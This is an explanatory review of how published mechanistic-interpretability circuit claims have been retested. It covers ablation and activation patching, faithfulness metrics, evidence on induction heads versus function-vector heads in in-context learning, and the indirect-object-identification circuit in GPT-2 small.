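# Independent Re-Examination of Published Circuit Claims in Neural Networks

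## What a circuit claim says and how one is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network by studying its internal parts. Training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, but leaves no record of what each part does, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. They often describe their findings as circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. A circuit claim is a published statement that a given circuit carries out a given behaviour, usually with an account of the algorithm it follows.

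Chris Olah and colleagues introduced the idea of circuits in 2020, and others soon applied it to language models. Researchers have since retested several of the best-known claims, sometimes their own, using new measurements, prompts and models, and have compared them with rival explanations. To judge the results, readers need to know roughly how a language model is built and what it means to switch part of it off.

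### The model as a graph

The language models in this literature are almost all transformers. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the token that comes next. It first turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what follows in a way that later circuit work adopted. Each position in the text has a residual stream, a running total that starts out as the token's vector. Two kinds of component read from this stream and add their results back into it. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Several heads work side by side in each layer, and each adds its output independently of the others. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, blocks of simple units called neurons) process each position separately. After layer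 *i* the stream holds

r_i = r_(i−1) + a_i + m_i

where a_i is the summed output of the layer's heads and m_i the output of its MLP. A component can only add, though it may add the negative of what an earlier one wrote. From the final total the model computes a score for every token it knows, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

Since the stream is a sum, any later component can read what any earlier one wrote, so it is natural to draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output reaches another's input. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, picked out 26 of them as the circuit for indirect object identification, which means completing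 "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, built circuits from single neurons. Others use features, which are directions in the network's activity that are each supposed to stand for one concept.

### Three statements in one claim

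Wang and colleagues attribute this algorithm to the 26 heads in their circuit: find the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. A claim of this kind has three parts: the heads are necessary, meaning the model loses the behaviour without them; they are sufficient, meaning they still produce the behaviour with everything else switched off; and they follow the stated algorithm. Any of the three can be false while the others are true.

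Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to separate the first two. Suppose a component C gives the right answer whenever A or B does. Then A suffices, but removing A changes nothing because B is still there. If C needs both, removing A ruins the answer, but A cannot produce it alone. Something like the first arrangement exists in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the chosen name to the output, performance fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found the opposite case in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which put six known circuits through statistical tests. A small circuit for continuing repeated text passed the test of whether removing it eliminates the ability, but failed the test of whether it performs like the whole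 model.

A circuit claim can identify the right components and still describe the wrong algorithm. A device that turns 2 and 2 into 4 could be adding or multiplying, and unplugging it would not show which. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that each was partly right.

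### Switching parts off and swapping them

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activity with an uninformative value and measuring how the output changes. The usual metric is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here Mary minus John. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than the alternatives. Components that raise both names equally don't affect it, and because components add to the residual stream, their contributions to the logit difference roughly add up too. However, it also rises when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's score.

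It is not obvious which replacement value is uninformative. Zero ablation sets the activity to 0. Wang and colleagues object that 0 is arbitrary, and that later components may rely on the average activity as a fixed offset. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the average activity over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever they share. Their reference prompts used the same sentence templates, filled with three unrelated names. An ablated head could still signal that a name belongs in this position, but not which name, or that one of the names had occurred twice. Resample ablation instead uses the value from a single other prompt.

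These options test different things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that under zero ablation the circuit must also determine that a name is needed, whereas mean ablation supplies that information. The paper lists six choices that define an ablation experiment, including the replacement value. Another of the six is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating an edge changes only what one component passes to one other.

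A badly chosen replacement value can make the test worthless. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe how models of three to four billion parameters learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. In one of these models, Qwen3-4B, they kept 67 attention heads running at the last position in the prompt and replaced the output of every other head there. They scored the result by the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. On one type of label, the intact model scored +1.13. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the score dropped to −0.79, but a random set of 67 heads scored −0.83 and keeping no heads scored −0.82. The test therefore could not distinguish the circuit from a random set or from no heads. Using averages over closely matched prompts did distinguish them.

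Activation patching is a more targeted relative of ablation. It replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, chosen to differ in a single respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. In the clean run the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its internal activity.
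2. In the corrupted run it reads "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run it reads the Colosseum prompt again, with one component's activity restored from the Eiffel Tower run.

With LD for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect of the patch is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If LD is +3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the component has restored half the difference and scores 0.5.

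Patching clean activity into the corrupted run identifies components that are sufficient to restore the answer. Patching corrupted activity into the clean run, which is the same operation as resample ablation, identifies components the answer depends on. In the either-or arrangement above, the first method identifies both A and B, and the second identifies neither. In either direction, patching reveals only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts here call for a city, so patching will not reveal whatever part of the model determines that the answer is a place.

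### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit, and researchers still use them. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference on the task, and F(C) is the circuit's, with everything outside the circuit ablated.

Faithfulness asks that F(C) be close to F(M). For the circuit of 26 heads the gap was 0.46 and F(M) was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. The faithfulness ratio is simply F(C) / F(M). Arora and colleagues correct it for the score F(∅) that is left when the entire model is ablated:

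(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

An invented model shows how the two ratios behave. It scores 4.0 on a task, and it still scores 1.0 with every head ablated because the right answers are common words. In total, four strong helper heads add 3.0, four weak helpers add 2.0, and two "brake" heads, which write against the right answer, subtract 2.0. The example assumes that these effects are additive.

| Heads left running | Logit difference | Plain ratio | Corrected ratio |
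|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strong helpers and brakes | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Strong helpers only | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All helpers, no brakes | 6.0 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| None | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The circuit with all the helpful heads and none of the negative ones scores 6.0, against the model's 4.0. This counts against the circuit, because the claim is about how the model produces its answers, and the excess means that the researcher has left out something that suppresses the answer. A ratio of 1.5 is as far off as one of 0.5. The circuit with only the strong helpful heads is more troubling. It matches the model's score with six of the ten heads missing, because omitting the weak helpful heads offsets omitting the negative ones. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the problem posed by such negative heads as unsolved. One partial remedy they mention is to compare the full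 output probabilities of circuit and model by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises a deviation in either direction but also picks up variation irrelevant to the behaviour being studied. Errors can also cancel across prompts. A circuit that scores 7.0 on one prompt and 1.0 on the next averages 4.0 without resembling the model on either, which is why Miller and colleagues want worst cases reported along with averages.

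Gao and Gao found a circuit in a real model that scored higher than the full model. After they enlarged the circuit to 189 heads, it scored 0.89 under resample ablation, compared with 0.55 for the intact model (a ratio of about 1.6). On another type of label, it scored 1.26, compared with 1.14 (a ratio of about 1.1). They conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism is located, and report that removing the remaining late heads helps the right answer. By the standard of faithfulness, that is a reason to call the circuit incomplete, since heads that suppress the right answer are part of how the model produces its output.

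A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one, a researcher who finds one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit but only half the explanation. To test for completeness, Wang and colleagues compare the circuit C with the model M after removing the same components from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where ∖K means "with K removed". In the example, if K is the whole circuit the researcher found, removing it leaves nothing of that circuit, but the model still works using the other one, so the gap is large. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a search that chose heads one at a time to widen the gap reached 3.09, close to the full model's score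 of 3.56. Their circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test. Later papers often use "completeness" for an easier test. Arora and colleagues ablate the circuit, keep the rest of the model, and call the circuit complete if the corrected ratio for what remains is near 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats a similar test as one of necessity.

A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. Removing heads one at a time would wrongly suggest that A and B are unnecessary in the either-or arrangement, because each compensates for the loss of the other. The test therefore requires that every head *v* have some set K of other heads such that removing *v* after K clearly changes F. All 26 heads passed, a few of them narrowly, with effects of around 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

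### Ways of checking a claim again

The easiest check is to rerun the original code. This catches slips and reported numbers that the code does not produce. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) argues that executing the code of interpretability papers exposes errors missed by reviewers who only read the text. But rerunning repeats any mistake in the code. The first version of Gao and Gao's ablation control averaged over prompts with two different pairs of labels, an error that can shift the score by up to a full unit, and a rerun would have returned the same wrong figures. Reimplementing the experiment from the paper's description avoids inheriting such bugs. If the new code gives the same result, that result probably does not depend on such a bug. If it gives a different result, either team may have made a mistake, or the paper may have left out a detail.

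Repeating an experiment with a different method shows how much of a finding depends on the model and how much on the method. Kevin Meng and colleagues had located the recall of facts in the early-middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling of GPT-2 small. They corrupted their prompts by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words, and patching then showed a clear peak around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the prompts by swapping in another subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak almost disappeared. Across settings, it was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. Zhang and Nanda do not go so far as to call the original result an illusion, and their experiment does not settle which result is right. A finding has stronger support when dissimilar methods agree on it. Arora and colleagues used neurons to repeat a case study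 that others had done with networks specially trained to extract features, and obtained analogous results. In that study, the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

New inputs test the scope of a claim. A patching result covers only the kind of prompt that produced it, and Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates. If a circuit fails on a sixteenth template, the claim still holds for the first 15. New inputs can provide stronger evidence against the proposed algorithm when the answer it predicts for them differs from the model's.

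Repeating a circuit analysis on a different model tests whether the claim generalizes. Gao and Gao found the same types of attention head in three models from three developers, but the heads were connected differently. In two of the models, later layers relay part of the information that the label-reading heads collect, while in Llama-3.2-3B those heads reach the output without the relay. A mismatch like this doesn't affect the claim about the first model, but it counts against extending that claim to transformers in general.

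The most demanding kind of re-examination is to propose a rival explanation, and it is the only check that can replace a bad algorithm with a better one. The rival must account for the evidence behind the original and come with an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. Without that experiment, the old evidence supports both.

### Four verdicts

Four words describe how a claim has fared. It has *held* if re-tests confirmed it as stated. It is *narrowed* if it proved true of less than originally claimed, for instance of fewer prompts, of only one model, or of a smaller share of the effect. It is *replaced* if a better account has superseded it, and *undecided* if the evidence is still divided. Several of these words can apply to one paper, because each of its three statements can be right or wrong independently of the others. For example, the list of heads may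 hold while the algorithm is replaced. If a re-test fails for reasons nobody has traced, the claim is undecided, no matter how bad the results are.

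## Induction heads: a mechanism confirmed, a role reduced

Language models are good at continuing repeated text. If "Mrs Dursley" has occurred once in a passage, a model that reaches "Mrs" again tends to give "Dursley" a high probability, even if that pair of words was absent from its training data. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues traced this ability, in very small transformers, to pairs of attention heads, and named the second head of each pair an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then proposed, much more broadly, that such heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. In-context learning is a model's improvement from material earlier in its input, with no change to its weights.

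The existence of induction heads and their share of in-context learning are separate claims, and they have fared differently.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position in the text. The more closely the query at the current position matches the key at an earlier one, the more attention the earlier position gets. The head then adds up the values, weighted by attention, and writes the result into the residual stream at the current position.

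Suppose the text contains token A followed by token B, and later A again. The two heads then work as follows:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token forward. The stream at B's position now carries two pieces of information: this token is B, and the one before it was A.
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token, A.
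3. The key at B's position comes from what the previous-token head wrote there, which is also A, so query and key match.
4. The induction head attends to B's position. Its value there comes from B itself, so the head's output raises the logit of B.

A one-layer model cannot do this. A head's attention score depends only on the two positions it compares, and B's position contains no information about A until a head in an earlier layer copies it there.

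Elhage and colleagues worked this out from the weights of two-layer models that had attention heads but no MLP layers. Nobody could read larger models in that way, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour instead. On a random sequence of tokens that repeats, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and must raise that token's logit (copying). Random tokens ensure that the head isn't relying on familiar word pairs. Later studies mostly score prefix matching alone. If the model reads 50 random tokens r_1 … r_50 and then the same tokens again, r′_1 … r′_50, the score is the average attention from each repeated token to the one that should come next:

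score = (1/50) Σ attention(r′_i → r_(i+1))

A head that always attended to the right place would score 1.

This definition does not specify the algorithm. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use a different one, in which the earlier head copies the *position* of the previous A and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. Both kinds of induction head pass the behavioural test.

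### From copying to most of in-context learning

The larger claim depends on a measure of in-context learning. A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, measured in nats. Olsson and colleagues subtracted the average loss on the 500th token of a text from the average loss on the 50th. The difference shows how much the model's predictions improve with the extra text.

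They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In the models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. (A gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.5.) Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form them, never showed much improvement.

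The paper offers six arguments and grades each one by size of model. It also grades separately the modest claim that induction heads contribute something and the strong claim that they contribute most. For large models the grades were:

| Argument | Contributes something | Contributes most |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form just when in-context learning improves | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
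| Changing the architecture so that the heads form sooner brings the improvement forward | Weak, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads in small models reduces in-context learning | No grade | No grade |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Plausibility | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism would help in-context learning and could extend to abstract matching | Medium, mechanistic | No grade |
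| Small and large models look alike on every measurement | Analogy | Analogy |

The change of architecture in the second argument is ingenious. Each head got a trainable number α, which mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before it:

k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here σ maps α into the range from 0 to 1. B's key now contains some of A without a previous-token head, so even a one-layer model can form induction heads. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The experiment suggests that induction heads are enough to produce the jump, but it gives little evidence about what else a large model might use.

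Ablation gave the best evidence, but only for small models. In those without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models, where the compute required grows faster than model size. It also noted that other heads that combine information across layers might form during the same period of training and contribute more to in-context learning in larger models. The strong claim about large models was therefore a hypothesis, with an overall grade of "medium, correlational". By 2025, two researchers who disputed the claim described it as the prevailing view.

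### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested the mechanism itself with causal scrubbing, a method it developed. The method checks whether an explanation has left anything out, while ordinary ablation checks whether a component matters.

The researcher first states which inputs to each component matter according to the explanation, then rewrites the model as a mathematically identical graph in which every path can receive its own input. Paths that matter under the explanation get the real text. All other paths get their activity from a different text chosen at random. If the explanation is complete, the model's predictions should be as good as before. If they get worse, a supposedly irrelevant path was carrying useful information. The method amounts to resample ablation applied at once to everything the explanation omits.

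Redwood applied it to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers, which had two induction heads and one clear previous-token head. The test used only positions where the current token is one after which induction tends to help. The intact model's loss there was 0.160. Running the induction heads on unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The gap of 0.053 is what the two heads contribute, and an explanation's score is the share of that gap it recovers, where L is the loss after scrubbing:

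share recovered = (0.213 − L) / 0.053

The simple account makes three statements about an induction head. Its query comes only from the current token, its key only from the previous-token head's copy of the preceding token, and its value only from the token at the attended position. Redwood scrubbed each separately and then all three together, and extended the account when the score was poor:

| Account | Query | Key | Value | All three |
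|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adding the average effect of every first-layer head on the current and preceding tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Letting query and key draw on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Treating three first-layer heads as if they attended only to the current token when forming the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The additions make sense. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which alters its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads have adapted to the altered version. Query and key probably need more than one token because a longer match, such as XAB … XA rather than AB … A, is better evidence of repetition. The last row deals with three heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Identical copies produce identical output, but the preceding accounts scrambled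 it by replacing the heads' attention with an average. Leaving these three heads and the previous-token head intact recovered 91 per cent. Redwood liked that account less because it doesn't explain what the four heads do.

In every row, the combined figure is close to the product of the other three (for the simple account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36). The omissions in query, key and value therefore seem to lower the combined figure roughly independently.

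The previous-token head, the match and the copy all survive into the final version, so the simple account's score of 35 per cent does not mean that two-thirds of it is false. Some of the researchers behind the 2022 paper had evidently not thought the simple account complete, since they guessed the result roughly right when Redwood described the experiment to them. The final 86 per cent also deserves some caution, because Redwood reached it by repeatedly adjusting the explanation against the same score, in one small model. Still, the gap between the two scores helps explain why a small circuit for repeated text can fail to perform like the whole model, as Shi and colleagues found.

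### Spare heads and sudden formation

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found the mechanism again in transformers trained without any language. Their two-layer models received an image of a handwritten character, its label, a second image and its label, and then one of the two images again. The task was to give that image's label. Labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the models could not solve the task by memorizing them. For a while the models chose between the two labels in the sequence and were right half the time. Accuracy then rose sharply to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

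All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. Removing any one of them made almost no difference, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. When Singh and colleagues switched off the other seven and kept only the strongest, accuracy was still 98 per cent, even though the usual logic of ablation would suggest that this head was dispensable. The strongest head and the other seven could therefore substitute for each other. The first layer also had redundant heads. Each of its three previous-token heads was enough by itself to lift at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The circuit therefore consists of two groups of heads with overlapping functions, rather than the single pair in the original description.

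The same study explains why induction heads appear so suddenly. The team trained new models with part of the circuit already in place and watched them learn the rest. Three parts mattered: copying the previous token forward, matching query to key, and copying the label to the output. The loss fell fairly smoothly when the model had to learn only the match or only the final copy, but it stalled and then dropped when the model had to learn two parts. A toy calculation shows why, using a model whose output is a product *abc* that training must raise to some target. The gradient for *a* is proportional to *bc*, so *a* hardly changes while *b* and *c* are close to zero, and the same is true of the other two. Once all three have grown a little, each speeds up the growth of the others.

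The claim that induction heads exist has held up. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes and from several developers, on both text and images, and Wang and colleagues found some in their circuit for indirect object identification. The two-step algorithm describes the core of what the heads do, but it accounted for only about a third of their effect in the one model where Redwood tested it completely.

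### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the ablations on large models that the 2022 paper lacked. They used Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304). They measured few-shot accuracy, not loss on later tokens. In a few-shot test, the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task, and the model must solve a new one.

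In one task the model had to label a sequence of four letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, like X H X H, and "Bar" if it was random. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy was as follows (guessing gives 50 per cent):

| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Ablate the top 1% of heads by prefix matching | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Ablate a random 1% | 85.9% | 86.9% |
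| Ablate the top 3% | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Ablate a random 3% | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Block only the induction pattern in the top 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads, so depth does not explain the difference. In Llama-3-8B, about ten heads out of a thousand accounted for most of the ability. The last row comes from a finer intervention, in which Crosbie and Shutova left the heads running but stopped each token from attending to the tokens that had followed similar ones earlier. In Llama-3-8B this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it did more.

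Results on ordinary language tasks pointed the same way, but less consistently. On a test of whether a sentence is subjective, ablating induction heads that made up 1 per cent of the heads in Llama-3-8B removed 63.8 per cent of the benefit from ten examples, while ablating random heads removed 11.8 per cent. On a hate-speech task, ablating induction heads had no more effect than ablating random ones. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning, but said their experiments could not show whether there were others.

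### Function-vector heads

By then there was a second candidate. Eric Todd and colleagues, and independently Roee Hendel and colleagues, had found that a model's activity contains a compact representation of the task it is doing. One such representation, called a function vector, is the sum of certain heads' average outputs over many prompts that ask for, say, the opposite of a word. Adding this vector to the model's activity on a prompt with no useful examples often makes the model start giving opposites. The heads that supply it are called function-vector heads.

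Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples were misleading. They then replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts for the same task. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

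function-vector score = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

This is activation patching with an average in place of a single clean run.

The 2 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores were mostly different from the 2 per cent with the highest function-vector scores. The two groups did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. But the scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked as high by function-vector score. Ablating a long list of induction heads will therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

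Yin and Steinhardt first ablated each kind without allowing for this and, much like Crosbie and Shutova, found that removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random ones, while removing function-vector heads still did a lot. The gap widened with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally.

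The design favours function-vector heads because their score measures how much they help with few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures only an attention pattern on random tokens. Ablating heads chosen for helping with few-shot tasks is likely to hurt few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks to choose and test the heads, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. But the bias cannot explain the other half of the result. If induction heads as such drove few-shot learning, ablating up to a fifth of all heads in order of induction score should have hurt performance more than ablating random heads, even with a few heads spared.

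This probably overturns Crosbie and Shutova's result only in part. They did not spare function-vector heads, so some of the damage they measured may belong to those. Their blocking experiment does not rule this out. It disables only the induction pattern, but in the letter tasks that also stops the final position from attending to the labels in the examples, and a function-vector head may well need those labels too. The difference in tasks could also matter. The answer to a letter task, "Foo" or "Bar", is already in the prompt, so a head that copies can supply it, whereas the answer is usually not in the prompt when the task is to translate a word into German. Running the letter tasks with function-vector heads spared would help to settle the matter.

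### Two measures of in-context learning

Few-shot accuracy and lower loss on later tokens both go by the name of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues knew this. They chose the loss measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, conceded that it fails to isolate particular abilities, and expected the two to go together on average. Yin and Steinhardt ran the same ablations against both measures and found that they come apart. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the loss difference by more than removing function-vector heads did, which is the opposite of what happened to few-shot accuracy. (In their smallest models neither kind mattered more than random heads by this measure.)

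Part of the reason is arithmetic. The loss measure is a difference between two positions, so damage that affects both equally cancels out. In this invented example, losing the function-vector heads makes predictions worse at both positions than losing the induction heads does, yet only the induction heads register:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
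| Without induction heads | 3.05 | 2.85 | 0.20 |
| Without function-vector heads | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |

Something similar happens in real models. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations with exclusions on three models of about 3 billion parameters that they had trained. They also plotted the damage at every position in texts of 4,096 tokens. With 9 per cent of heads removed, the damage from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. Subtracting the loss at one position from the loss at another cancels most of the constant damage but keeps the growing damage. In the one conventional model, function-vector heads mattered more even for predicting late tokens, although induction heads had the larger effect on the difference.

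The difference can also mislead in the other direction. Olsson and colleagues noticed that ablating most heads other than induction heads made in-context learning appear to improve. They attributed this to ablation making ordinary prediction worse, which leaves more errors for the context to correct. In the training runs that Kapl and colleagues followed, the difference shrank while few-shot performance rose, because predictions of early tokens improved faster than predictions of late ones.

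The choice of measure therefore accounts for most of the apparent conflict with the 2022 paper. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads does more damage than removing function-vector heads when measured by loss difference, as the 2022 paper did, and Kapl and colleagues found the same. The gap shrank in larger models in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments. For few-shot accuracy, the 2022 paper had only a few examples of suggestive heads. Yin and Steinhardt also disagree with Crosbie and Shutova, but both pairs used few-shot accuracy, so that disagreement must come from the overlap between the two kinds of head, and perhaps from the tasks.

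### How training changes the balance

Two studies tested whether changing how models are trained would change how much they rely on induction heads. Kapl and colleagues compared a conventional 36-layer model with a grown model and a looped model. The grown model started with four layers and reached 36 during training by repeatedly duplicating layers in the middle. The looped model had 28 separate layers and used eight of them twice. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

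The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the conventional model did. When the team ablated larger fractions of these heads, few-shot performance and the loss difference both fell further. Late in long texts, induction heads even became more important for prediction than function-vector heads. Duplication helps explain the result for the grown model, in which ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. But function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot performance in all three models, which independently confirms Yin and Steinhardt's finding on models they had not tested. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between the three could be due to chance. If they are real, the relative importance of the two kinds of head depends on how a model is built, and no single figure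 will hold for all transformers.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, changed the training data instead. They mixed in snippets made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again, which train only the copying that induction heads perform. Initially, half of the natural texts came with a snippet, and the share fell steadily to zero. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, with the same number of training steps whether or not the data contained snippets. The snippets did not reliably improve few-shot performance. On a suite of simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best.

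Sabry and Belz also ablated the strongest induction heads in each layer. In the 1-billion-parameter models, this cut the score on the simple tasks by 19.5 per cent after natural training and by 14.5 per cent after training with snippets. Random ablation cut it by 4.0 and 2.6 per cent, respectively. They conclude that training can produce a mechanism without making the model depend on it, and suggest that the snippets created spare induction heads that could stand in for one another. That would fit the redundancy in Singh and colleagues' models.

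The study's evidence is weaker than its summary suggests. According to the summary, the snippets reliably increased induction activity. In the two smaller model sizes, induction heads did appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers, with no clear gain in performance. At 1 billion parameters the pattern reversed. The model trained on natural text had higher early peaks, and 12 of its heads had positive induction scores, against 6 in the model trained on forward copies. So in the one case where few-shot performance clearly differed, the better model also had more induction activity. The ablation results for the smallest models are also noisy, since removing random heads raised one model's score by 17 per cent. And because the snippets replaced some natural text, the models trained on them had less natural text to learn from. The study shows that a higher induction score does not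 guarantee better few-shot learning, but not that the two are unrelated.

Re-examination has narrowed the claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning. The claim still holds for small attention-only models. In models above a billion parameters, function-vector heads better explain few-shot accuracy on ordinary language tasks, and induction heads probably matter most when the answer is already in the prompt. The original claim was about the loss on later tokens. Induction heads clearly help reduce that loss, but whether they account for most of the improvement in large models is undecided, because comparing two kinds of head does not measure how much of the total either one contributes.

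Induction heads could also matter more during training than afterwards. In the seven Pythia models, which are open and have saved training checkpoints, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads emerged and kept rising long after they had formed. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. They suspect that models need induction heads, the simpler mechanism, to learn function-vector heads. They propose testing this by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

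## Indirect object identification: the described algorithm against new prompts and models

Induction heads also appear in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small, but they serve a different function there. The model's task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit's 26 heads supposedly find the names, drop any that occurs twice and output the remaining one. The task has since become a standard test case in interpretability, so researchers have tested this claim on many new prompts and models. Their results support the list of heads more strongly than the algorithm.

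### One prompt through seven classes of head

Five positions in the prompt matter: "Mary", the first "John", the word after it ("went"), the second "John", and the final "to", where the model predicts the next word.

| Class | Heads | Works at | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Copies forward the information that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and passes on its position |
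| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attends to "went", thanks to the previous-token heads, and also passes on the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Attends to the second "John" and steers the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | Attends to names and lowers their logits |
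| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Takes over the copying if the name movers are removed |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a head sends along chosen routes only. They then checked each class separately. The name movers gave the right name 0.59 of their attention on average. When the team passed a name through a name mover's weights, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Patching the four S-inhibition heads shifted the name movers' attention back towards the first "John".

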